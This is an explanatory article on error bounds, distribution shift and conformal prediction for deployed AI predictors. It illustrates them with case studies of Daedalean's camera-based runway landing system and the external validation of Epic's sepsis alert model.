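# Model error, drift and uncertainty bounds: how guarantees for deployed AI prediction systems are written and when they hold

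## What model error, drift and an uncertainty bound are

An AI prediction system takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's chart, and guesses something its users do not yet know. Its error rate is the share of guesses that are wrong. The conditions of use change after testing, which engineers call drift. Because nobody can test every case, the error rate is also uncertain, so statisticians describe it with a bound, a figure that the error rate stays below with a stated probability. A guarantee for a system in use has to account for error, drift and this uncertainty, and it holds only under assumptions about how the test conditions relate to the conditions of use.

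Most of the tools for bounding a model's error are older than the AI systems they are used on. Clopper and Pearson published exact limits for an unknown proportion in 1934, and Hoeffding's inequality dates from 1963. Conformal prediction, which puts a margin of error around the output of any model, goes back to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues in the late 1990s. All three treat the model as a black box, so they work for large neural networks as well as simple formulas.

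### Error on a test and error in use

Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, labels pictures from a roadside camera "animal" or "clear". Its makers set aside 1,000 pictures not used in training, label them by hand, and find that the classifier got 50 wrong: 14 of the 700 taken in daylight, 16 of the 200 taken at dusk, and 20 of the 100 taken at night.

A loss is a number that scores one prediction against the truth. The simplest is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The risk of a classifier h is its expected loss over a stated distribution of cases, a distribution being the rule that gives each possible case its probability. The empirical risk is the average loss on a finite sample. If Z stands for one case (an input X with its true outcome Y) and ℓ for the loss, then

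R(h) = E ℓ(h, Z)

R̂(h) = (1/n) × the sum of ℓ(h, Zᵢ) over the n cases in the sample

which is the notation of Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*. The camera's empirical risk is 5%. Its risk is unknown, because nobody has the distribution of all the pictures the camera could ever take.

Hoeffding's inequality connects the two. Suppose the test cases are independent draws from one distribution, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the makers settled on the classifier before they looked at the test cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

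R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and ln(1/δ) = ln 20 is about 3.0. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0387, so the bound on the camera's true error is 5% plus 3.9 points, or about 8.9%.

To prove the bound, let Δ be the gap R − R̂. By Hoeffding's lemma, the average of e^(λΔ) is at most e^(λ²/(8n)) for any positive λ. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. Applying this to e^(λΔ) and taking logarithms gives Δ ≤ λ/(8n) + ln(1/δ)/λ with probability at least 1 − δ. Choosing λ = √(8n ln(1/δ)) minimizes the right-hand side and gives the formula above. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many pictures.

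The 95% describes the procedure, not any single bound. If the makers repeated the procedure with fresh test sets, at most one in twenty would produce a bound below the true risk, but they cannot tell whether their own bound is one of those.

Hoeffding's inequality covers any loss between 0 and 1, so it gives a looser bound than necessary when each prediction is simply right or wrong. In that case the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a run of biased coin flips, and this distribution has an exact formula. The exact bound is the largest true error rate that would still produce 50 or fewer mistakes in 1,000 at least 5% of the time. For the camera, it is about 6.3%, compared with 8.9% from Hoeffding's inequality.

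The method is called binomial-tail inversion. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) argued that it should replace the usual ways of reporting test results. In one of its examples, with 38 errors in 100 cases, Hoeffding's square-root formula puts the true error between 26% and 50%, and the exact binomial calculation puts it between 30% and 47%. The difference grows as errors become rare. With no errors in 1,000 cases, Hoeffding's upper bound is 3.9% and the exact one is 0.3%. The textbook method of adding two standard deviations does worse than either, because it gives a margin of zero when no errors are observed. Engineers still use the exact method. *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control* (2026) holds back part of the data, counts the samples on which a learned model of a machine is off by more than a set tolerance, and inverts the binomial to bound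 how often that happens.

Langford says that independent draws are the only assumption in his framework that nobody can verify. A thousand frames from a single evening show the same few deer and provide much less evidence than a thousand frames from different nights. His other condition, that the classifier be fixed before the test, is easy to break by accident, for example through cross-validation, in which researchers split the data into parts, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and rotate. The training sets overlap, so the results depend on each other, and Gorriz shows that splitting the data more finely does not necessarily add evidence.

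### Source, target and three kinds of shift

Both bounds concern the source distribution, S, from which the test pictures were drawn. The target distribution, T, is the distribution of cases the system handles in use. Any difference between the two is distribution shift, and drift is distribution shift that unfolds over time. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) describes the usual aim as bounding the error on the target by the error on the source plus some measure of the shift.

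Researchers classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so S(x) differs from T(x), but the distribution of y given x stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model that learned from daytime images and then runs at night. In label shift, outcomes become more or less frequent, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. In *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025), prevention makes an infection rarer, but those who catch it have the same symptoms as earlier patients. In concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same, but the distribution of y given x changes. For example, a well-written email that appeared to come from a bank used to be genuine, until fraudsters learned to write well.

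Someone who watches only the incoming pictures can notice that more of them are dark, but can't detect pure concept shift, because it doesn't change the inputs. Detecting it requires fresh labels.

Real changes seldom involve only one kind of shift. A camera moved to another valley may record both more night traffic and more deer. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that covariate shift and label shift are popular because they are intuitive and easy to compute with, but that critics find either one alone too narrow for common tasks. It studies a broader kind of shift, which arises when a label shift and a covariate shift occur one after the other.

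Total variation distance is one measure of how large a shift is. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For a finite list of categories, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the category probabilities. The test pictures were 70% daylight, 20% dusk and 10% night. If the new valley produces 50%, 20% and 30%, and the pictures and labels within each category are distributed as before, the distance is half of 0.2 + 0 + 0.2, which is 0.2. The probability of a night picture differs by this amount, from 10% in the test set to 30% in the new valley.

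A mistake by the classifier is also an event, so its probability cannot change by more than the distance. That gives a simple guarantee for right-or-wrong losses:

risk on T ≤ risk on S + total variation distance between S and T

If the true error rates in daylight, dusk and night equal the observed ones, 2%, 8% and 20%, the risk in the new valley is 1% + 1.6% + 6%, or 8.6%. The exact bound of 6.3%, which was correct for the source, is therefore false here. Hoeffding's bound of 8.9% still holds, but only because it was loose. The guarantee that includes the distance allows a risk of up to 25%. It holds but is too loose to be very useful, because it has to cover the worst case, in which the classifier gets every additional picture wrong. A tighter bound requires more knowledge of what has changed, and even the distance of 0.2 required someone to count pictures in the new valley or assume the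 figure.

### Prediction sets and the rank argument

Many systems predict a quantity, such as the length of a bus journey. A forecast of 31 minutes is almost never exact, so a range is more useful to a passenger. A prediction set is a set or interval of possible outcomes, and its coverage is the probability, or the frequency, with which it contains the true one. Conformal prediction is a method that sizes such sets from a model's past errors.

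Conformal prediction requires data points to be exchangeable, which is a weaker condition than independence. Data points are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are names pulled from a hat without replacement, although each draw affects the next. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give an example with two binary values, where the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8, and (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8. The two values depend on each other, but swapping them does not change the joint distribution. Drift breaks exchangeability. If the roads get busier every month, the newest journey is likely to be among the slowest, so the order of the journeys carries information about how long they take.

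The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Fit the model on one part of the data and then leave it alone.
2. Run it on n further cases, the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. Choose an allowed miss rate α. Multiply 1 − α by n + 1, round up, and call the result k. Let q be the k-th smallest error.
4. For a new case, report the forecast plus or minus q.

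With 99 calibration journeys and a 90% target, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 7 minutes, a forecast of 31 minutes becomes an interval from 24 to 38.

If the errors are exchangeable and there are no ties, this interval has exactly a 90% chance of containing the true time. When the new journey's error is ranked together with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 old errors are smaller, so it does not exceed the 90th smallest old error and the interval contains the true time. If its rank is 91 or higher, at least 90 old errors are smaller and the interval misses.

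Without ties, the coverage is k/(n + 1). *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction* (Tibshirani, 2022) shows that this figure always lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage. The "plus one" in step 3 accounts for the new case. With 100 calibration errors, the rule takes the 91st smallest, because the 90th would cover only 90 times in 101, slightly under the 90% target. With eight errors or fewer, k is larger than n, and only an infinitely wide interval meets the guarantee.

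The argument does not depend on how good the model is. Tibshirani reports simulations with 200 observations and 2,000 input variables in which the intervals from five quite different fitting methods all had close to 90% coverage. The length of the intervals followed each method's test error fairly closely, so less accurate models tended to have wider intervals.

The argument requires calibration data that played no part in training or choosing the model. A model fits its training cases more closely than new ones, so intervals built from its training errors miss too often. Even choosing between two finished models by their average error on the calibration set voids the guarantee, which Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise.

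Any score that rises when an outcome looks less plausible can replace the size of the error. For a classifier that assigns a probability to each label, the score can be the negative of that probability, and the prediction set then contains the labels whose probability is at or above a threshold.

When exchangeability fails, coverage can fall below its target. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) defines the coverage gap as the target coverage minus the coverage achieved. A 90% interval that contains the truth 82% of the time has a gap of eight percentage points. Weighted forms of conformal prediction, which statisticians have tried on election and electricity data, count some calibration errors more heavily than others to keep the gap small.

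### Three readings of "90% coverage"

The rank argument guarantees coverage only on average, over both future cases and the calibration sets that might have been drawn. Once the 99 bus journeys have been collected, the interval's coverage on future journeys is fixed, at perhaps 87% or 93%. For independent draws without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of this coverage across calibration sets, a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is three percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is about one point. Exchangeability alone is enough to guarantee the average, but not this concentration around it.

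A passenger who travels only at rush hour wants 90% coverage for rush-hour journeys, which a guarantee averaged over all journeys doesn't ensure. If a fifth of journeys fall in the rush hour, coverage of 70% then and 95% at other times averages exactly 90%, so the guarantee still holds. The most ambitious remedy would be to promise 90% coverage at every single input, whatever the distribution. Tibshirani cites a theorem by Vovk, and by Lei and Wasserman, that any method that does this must produce intervals of unbounded length around any input value that has zero probability of occurring exactly, which includes every value of a continuous measurement.

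A less ambitious remedy is to fix a short list of groups in advance and calibrate each one separately, though this leaves smaller calibration sets, such as 20 rush-hour journeys instead of 99. Another is to divide each error by an estimate of how noisy that sort of case is. In one of Tibshirani's examples, this made coverage more even across inputs and shortened the average interval from 1.25 to 1.11, while overall coverage barely changed, at 89.9% against 89.7%.

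The phrase can also mean a frequency over a long run, such as about 900 of the last 1,000 intervals containing the truth. This reading needs no assumption about the data, because a method can widen its intervals after a miss and narrow them after a hit, which moves the count towards the target even on data chosen by an adversary. For the same reason, it guarantees little about any particular day. For example, a forecaster who issues an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth captures the truth exactly 90% of the time.

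*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) examines how far the long-run reading conflicts with correct coverage at each moment. Over 1,000 independent days, a perfect 90% interval misses about 100 times, but the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000), or 9.5. A rule that forces the count closer to 100 than that has to make some intervals deliberately too wide or too narrow. The paper's rule therefore lets the observed frequency deviate from the target by at most a constant times T^(−β) after T rounds, where a larger β is stricter. For β up to one half, the paper gives a single method that satisfies the rule on every sequence of data and, if the data are independent draws, matches the rate at which split conformal prediction learns. Beyond one half, the accumulated departure from perfect intervals must grow at least like T^β, even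 for someone who knows the distribution. These results concern growth rates, so they leave open how much departure a strict rule causes over a short run.

### Noise, ignorance and what a guarantee needs

An interval can be wide because of aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty, or both. *JUCAL* (2026) uses the standard definitions: aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome that would remain even if the true distribution were known, and epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about that distribution, which is expected to shrink with more data. The distinction is less firm than these definitions suggest. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model can explain what a simpler one treats as noise. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of data from ordinary use removes the epistemic uncertainty,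 but a single observation of a different kind does.

A guarantee depends most on what sort of data support it and whether those data still describe the conditions of use. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, require any claim that an AI system is reliable to include a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They add that the evidence is valid only while the conditions stay materially the same, so someone has to keep monitoring the system after release, as with medical software after approval.

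To interpret any guarantee for a deployed predictor, we therefore need to know what its makers measured, what they assumed, and what follows. The roadside camera's makers measured 50 mistakes on 1,000 pictures. They assumed that the pictures were independent draws and that nobody tuned the classifier on them. It follows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 6.3% on roads with the same mix of pictures as the test. An error rate for the next valley would require another measurement or assumption.

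## Landing guidance for aircraft: bounding a network's error from test data

At a large airport, a pilot can follow radio beams that mark the path down to the runway. Many small airfields have no such beams, and satellite positioning can fail or be jammed. Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds software for autonomous flight, developed a landing system that relies on one forward-facing camera. Between 2019 and 2021 it worked with regulators on how to certify a neural network for such a task. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the first joint report in 2020. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), Daedalean's report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the fullest account of the landing system, including the network, its data and two test flights.

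### From a picture to a position

The camera takes six pictures a second. A neural network called the detector finds the runway in each picture, and the software cuts out a square around the runway and shrinks the square to 128 by 128 pixels. A second network, the extractor, computes six numbers from this square: the two coordinates of the vanishing point, where the lines of the runway's edges meet, three angles, and the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the near end of the runway. Ordinary software combines these numbers with the runway's width, taken from a database, to calculate the aircraft's position and which way it points. It needs the width because a narrow runway close by looks the same as a wide one further off.

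The extractor also outputs 21 numbers that describe how uncertain the first six are. Four extractors of the same design, trained from different random starting values, run in parallel. The system averages their estimates and treats their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A filter then combines the estimates from successive images.

To measure the error, trained staff marked the runway by hand on more than 200,000 real pictures from 14 airports, and Daedalean compared the network's outputs with these marks. Daedalean kept several sets of about 2,000 pictures out of training. The table gives the error in the vertical coordinate of the vanishing point on four of these sets, for a snapshot of the network after 275 rounds of training. If the stated standard deviations were right, about 68% of the errors would fall within one standard deviation.

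| Pictures kept out of training | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile (pixels) | Errors within the stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames from flights used in training | 1.6 | 16.8 | 73% |
| Whole approaches at Buochs, a runway used in training | 1.0 | 15.9 | 81% |
| Whole approaches at Brno, a runway used in training | 6.2 | 52.8 | 23% |
| Runways absent from training | 16.8 | 292.4 | 23% |

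The random frames are an easy test, because the training set may contain a picture taken a fraction of a second earlier. On new runways the median error is ten times larger, and about three-quarters of errors exceed the stated standard deviation. Balduzzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the network memorized some features of its training runways.

All four are validation sets, which developers use to choose between models. To save time and money, the project tested on these sets instead of collecting a separate test set. This weakens any guarantee based on them, because the simple bounds require the model to be fixed before anyone looks at the test cases.

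### Two test flights in Florida

On March 31, 2021, a Cessna 182 carrying the system flew eighteen approaches in Florida, with FAA staff observing. On the first approach, the system engaged 1.9 nautical miles from the runway, and its guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the descent. At Vero Beach, an airport that was not in the training data, the system performed well on all the approaches to one runway. On the shorter runway beside it, the system succeeded on two of four approaches. On the other two, the detector found several runways at once, the system's uncertainty rose, and it gave no guidance.

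The system lost the runway for a few seconds during abrupt turns because the onboard computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. On another approach, it underestimated its distance and height because the runway width in the database was slightly wrong. The last landing took place in low light, well outside the system's design conditions, and the system did not engage. The FAA pilots remarked that they could see the runway in the evening when the system could not detect it.

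Most of these failures arose outside the extractor, so even a perfect bound on its error would not have covered the slow computer, the parallel runways or the wrong width.

### Why bounds over a class of models are loose

Statistical learning theory can bound a network's error without any held-out data. The bound covers every model that training could have produced, so it also covers the one that training did produce. Suppose the class contains M models and each answer is simply right or wrong. The method applies Hoeffding's inequality to each of the M models with an allowed failure probability of δ/M. These probabilities add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the class satisfies

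R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

where R̂(h) is the error on the n training cases. The cost of covering the whole class is the term ln M. For infinite classes, a similar formula replaces it with a term that depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way.

Each of Daedalean's extractors has about 2.25 million parameters. If each parameter takes up 32 bits, the class has M = 2^72,000,000 members, and ln M is about 50 million. If an estimate counts as wrong when it misses by more than some tolerance, the margin with 200,000 independent training pictures is √(50,000,000 / 400,000), or about 11. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is useless. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take 2.5 billion independent pictures.

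The bound is so loose because the class includes networks that have memorized the training pictures and fail on everything else. Newer bounds use properties of the trained network, such as how far it can be compressed, but they are still weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one for ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, that guarantees an accuracy of just over 5% where the accuracy on held-out pictures was 65%.

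With held-out data the class shrinks to a single model, so M is 1 and the term ln M disappears. A test on 2,000 independent pictures then gives a margin of 2.7 percentage points at 95% confidence, however large the network is. If the developers choose the best of ten finished networks on those same pictures, M is 10 and the margin rises only to 3.6 points. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore recommend held-out data for the numerical guarantee and complexity-based bounds as a check for overfitting.

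Their own calculation bounds the average and the spread of the errors in each of the six outputs. They divide each error by its stated standard deviation and assume that the results follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average error then differs from the measured one by at most

√2 × σ × erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

where σ is the true standard deviation of these scaled errors and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function tied to the normal distribution. They take σ to be below 5, a cautious figure, and set δ at about eight in a billion. For a million test pictures the margin is 0.029. The measured average for the horizontal coordinate of the vanishing point was 0.284, so the true one would lie between 0.255 and 0.313.

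The million pictures are hypothetical. Collecting them would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and twenty annotators would need about six weeks to mark them. The calculation uses averages from the much smaller validation sets and assumes that a million-picture test would give the same figures. It also leaves out one runway on which the errors were clearly biased. The normal curve fitted well except at the extremes, where the dangerous errors are.

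### What testing can prove about rare failures

How rare a failure must be depends on its consequences. When the system only advises a pilot in daylight, Balduzzi and colleagues class most failures as minor because the pilot can land by eye, but they class wrong guidance without a warning as major. If an autopilot follows the guidance with no human to check it, the same undetected error is catastrophic because the aircraft can fly into the ground. They assign the guidance function to assurance level C in the advisory case and to level A, the strictest, in the autonomous case.

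It gives no numerical failure rates for these classes, but aviation authorities do. For large transport aircraft, a catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. FAA guidance for small aircraft is less strict, allowing light single-engine aircraft such as the Cessna up to one catastrophic failure in a million hours and one major failure in 10,000 hours.

If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, the bound is close to ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. If each hour of flight counts as one trial, the targets require the following amounts of testing.

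| Target | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one aircraft flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| Major failure, light aircraft: 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic failure, light aircraft: 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| Catastrophic failure, large aircraft: 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

If one failure occurs during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the required time grows by more than half. If the developers then retrain the network, they have a new model and must start counting again.

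The million-picture test falls far short of these targets. Forty-six hours without a failure would show only that failures occur less often than about once every 15 hours. Eighteen flawless approaches in Florida would have bounded the failure rate only at 15% per approach. Given a fleet and enough time, testing the whole system could support its use as an adviser to the pilot of a light aircraft, but it can't support an autonomous landing system for an airliner.

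### Redundancy, filtering and the independence assumption

Engineers close this gap by dividing the system into parts whose failure rates can be established by testing, then multiplying those rates. Suppose two guidance channels each fail on one landing in 30,000. Establishing that rate takes about 90,000 failure-free landings per channel. If the channels fail independently, both fail together on one landing in 900 million.

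The result depends heavily on the two channels failing independently. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both channels, they fail together on one landing in three million, which is 300 times as often as if their failures were independent. Showing that shared causes are rarer than that is as hard as testing the pair directly.

Daedalean's four extractors have the same design and the same training data, so a runway unlike any in the data is new to all of them. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a full assessment would have to study and justify the differences in how the four fail. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, analyze a hypothetical system with cameras on the nose and both wings that keeps an aircraft centered on the runway after touchdown. The three cameras protect against a broken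 lens, but fog would obscure all three views. A camera and a satellite receiver have less in common than three cameras do, which is one of Daedalean's arguments for its system, although both kinds of guidance depend on stored data about the runway.

Filtering over successive frames adds redundancy, because the tracking software drops a runway only after the detector has missed it in a set number of consecutive frames. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate the chance of losing the runway during five minutes of tracking when the detector misses it in one frame in ten. The chance is 1.6% if the limit is five frames and 1.6 in ten million if it is ten. They assume for simplicity that misses in different frames are independent.

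If instead a miss is followed by another miss 80% of the time, with the overall rate still one in ten, misses come in spells that average five frames, less than a second. There are about 36 spells in five minutes, and 13% of them last ten frames or more, so the tracker almost certainly loses the runway at least once. If misses were independent, the same miss rate would make the chance of this one in six million.

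Daedalean measured the extractor's errors over time, but not how detector misses cluster. The extractor's errors remained correlated for about three seconds, or 18 pictures. A million consecutive pictures therefore estimate an average only about as well as 56,000 independent ones, and the margin grows from 0.029 to about 0.12. The pictures also come from a limited number of runways, and the errors on one runway can share a bias that lasts for the whole approach.

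A Kalman filter smooths the final position by combining each new estimate with a prediction from the aircraft's motion, weighting both by their uncertainty. It also assumes that errors are independent and average zero. Averaging 18 independent errors would reduce the noise about fourfold, but averaging does little to reduce errors that move together and nothing to reduce a constant bias. In simulations by Balduzzi and colleagues, the filter removed most of the noise on a straight and a curved approach, but they drew the errors independently from frame to frame, using the figures that left out the biased runway. They recommend that a complete analysis include the correlation between errors or use a filter designed for it.

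Monitors turn undetected failures into detected ones. In Daedalean's hazard analysis, wrong guidance that comes with a warning is only a minor failure, even in the autonomous case, because the aircraft can switch to another landing method. According to the analysis, the catastrophic failures require a monitor independent of the landing system.

### The operational design domain

These rates, like any guarantee from test data, apply only within the operational design domain, the declared set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For Daedalean's system, the aircraft must be between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent angle between 2.5 and 8 degrees, and less than 5 degrees off to the side. Visibility must exceed 4 kilometers, the sun must be more than 5 degrees above the horizon, and the runway must have a hard surface with visible markings. The developers also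 translated these conditions into limits on the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the picture.

After declaring a domain, developers have to argue in two steps that the test data represent it. The first step is completeness, which means that the data cover every part of the domain. The second is representativeness, a stronger condition that also requires situations to appear in the data about as often as they do in use. The bounds need representativeness because they apply only to the distribution the test data come from.

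Daedalean checked completeness by dividing the range of positions into 1,000 cells. About 700 contained at least one picture. The empty cells were mostly situations that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep descent from far off to one side. The data also had no desert surroundings or runways wider than 50 meters, and too little bad weather. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the data are not complete enough. Because one picture is enough to fill a cell, even full coverage would provide little information about the error rate in each cell. Balduzzi and colleagues did not estimate how often each situation occurs in use, which is needed to test whether the data are representative.

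The list of parameters omits some relevant conditions. To look for them, the developers blurred small patches of pictures and recorded how much the calculated position changed. It changed most when they blurred the runway's edges and corners or the horizon, and little when they blurred other areas. This suggests that the network uses sensible features, but the test covers only the pictures they tried.

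During a flight, an out-of-distribution detector checks whether each input resembles the data the guarantee is based on. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the second joint report by EASA and Daedalean, call this essential for any guarantee on new data. Some of Daedalean's checks are conventional, such as comparing a rough satellite position with the domain's limits. Another rejects a picture when the uncertainty from the four extractors is well above its usual level in training.

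Balduzzi and colleagues tested this last check on false detections from earlier flights, in which the runway detector had mistaken something else for a runway. At the chosen threshold, the check accepted 96.4% of the genuine runway pictures, and 98.6% of the pictures it accepted were genuine. A looser threshold would have accepted 99.1% of the genuine pictures, but only 87.6% of the accepted pictures would have been genuine. The genuine runways it rejected were very far away, very close or hard to see. The test covers only one kind of abnormal input, and the check was switched off during the Florida flights because it was unfinished. The check also depends on the extractors it is checking, so it can miss an error on which all four confidently agree.

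### Measuring the boundary: the competence envelope

People fix a declared domain in advance, and they may list the wrong conditions. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proposes measuring the boundary while the system runs. It describes the system's operating conditions with four quantities: how far the inputs have drifted, how scarce the data are, how contaminated the inputs are, and how short the system is of computing resources. The competence envelope is the region of these conditions in which two guarantees both hold: the model's prediction sets reach their target coverage, and its explanations stay faithful to how it computes its answers. As any combination of these conditions worsens, the envelope ends where the first of the two guarantees fails.

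They require the second guarantee because of a theorem about the limits of testing predictions. A copy of a reliable model could be made to respond also to a feature absent from every test case, such as a kind of runway marking that none of the test airports has. The two models would give identical outputs throughout the test, so their accuracy, calibration and coverage would be the same, but the copy would fail when the feature appeared in use. Only inspecting the model's internal sensitivities can tell the two apart before deployment.

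The theorem proves that such pairs exist, but Shakhovska and colleagues do not claim that deployed models typically contain such a feature. The theorem also concerns certification in advance, so a monitor that examines inputs in flight could still detect the new marking. Their measure of faithfulness compares a model's sensitivities with a reference profile, so a model would get a perfect score for matching a reference that already relied on the wrong feature.

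On texts about climate change, their monitor, which needs no labels, predicted errors up to six years ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between its signal and the later error. Letting the system abstain when the monitor gave a warning cut the error by 28%. A landing system would need its own version of these measurements, and they would miss some faults. For example, the wrong runway width in Florida did not change the pictures, so no drift statistic computed from pictures could have detected it.

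### What the regulators ask developers to show

EASA and Daedalean mainly produced a development procedure, which they call the W-shaped process. It extends the usual cycle for aviation software, in which engineers write requirements, build to them and verify each one. Developers must also define the operating conditions, collect data to match, keep the test data away from the people who train the network, and check at the end that the data were adequate. They then repeat the performance tests on the flight computer, because converting a network to new hardware can change its outputs.

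EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* builds on this work. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not yet more advanced automation. Its objectives include complete and representative data, control of bias and variance, robustness, and the absence of unintended behavior. The demands increase with the risk of the application. EASA describes these objectives as a first usable set, not definitive guidance, and as the basis for formal rules.

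EASA began formal rulemaking in November 2025, when it opened Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 for comment. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to add the specifications to the rules for particular areas of aviation. These proposals do not bind applicants until EASA adopts a final text.

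In the United States, Paul and colleagues warned in July 2026 that existing certification standards may not be adequate for systems that use AI. They base their safety argument on three properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approval. Intent means the specification describes the behavior people need. Correctness means the system does what the specification says under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means anything in the system beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm. Innocuity is the hardest to show for a neural network, because nobody can tell from its millions of parameters what else it will respond to.

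## Sepsis alerts in hospitals: what happens to an error rate in a new place

Aviation regulators ask developers to declare where a system will operate and to test it there. Hospitals often install prediction software without testing it on their own patients, so hundreds of them rely on an error rate measured in one other place.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs resemble those of many other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model to flag likely cases. Its first version is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs, such as laboratory results and medications, and converts the sum into a risk score. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and staff see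 an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

### The Michigan validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations (7%). A hospitalization counted as sepsis if it met federal surveillance criteria, or if it had a diagnostic code for sepsis and recorded signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction.

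The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documents, but at Michigan the AUC was 0.63.

Michigan alerted its staff at a score of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range. The published totals imply the following counts.

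| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and did not flag 83% of the other patients (its specificity). Of its alerts, 12% were correct (its precision), so staff had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. That number would rise to 109 if they re-evaluated patients at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

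The plain error rate is a poor way to judge a sepsis alert. The model was wrong on 7,837 hospitalizations, or 20.4%, but a model that never gave an alert would have been wrong on only 6.6%. For a rare and dangerous condition, an error measure has to weight a missed case more heavily than a false alarm, because otherwise never alerting would rank as the best option.

Epic replied that the threshold was low, to suit a rapid response team that wants to miss few cases, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It also said the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. The argument about the threshold is fair for precision, because a higher threshold reduces false alarms, but it can't explain the AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold.

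Karandeep Singh, who led the study, gives a different explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had labeled its development cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team left out scores that came after clinicians had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of sepsis that matters less to patients.

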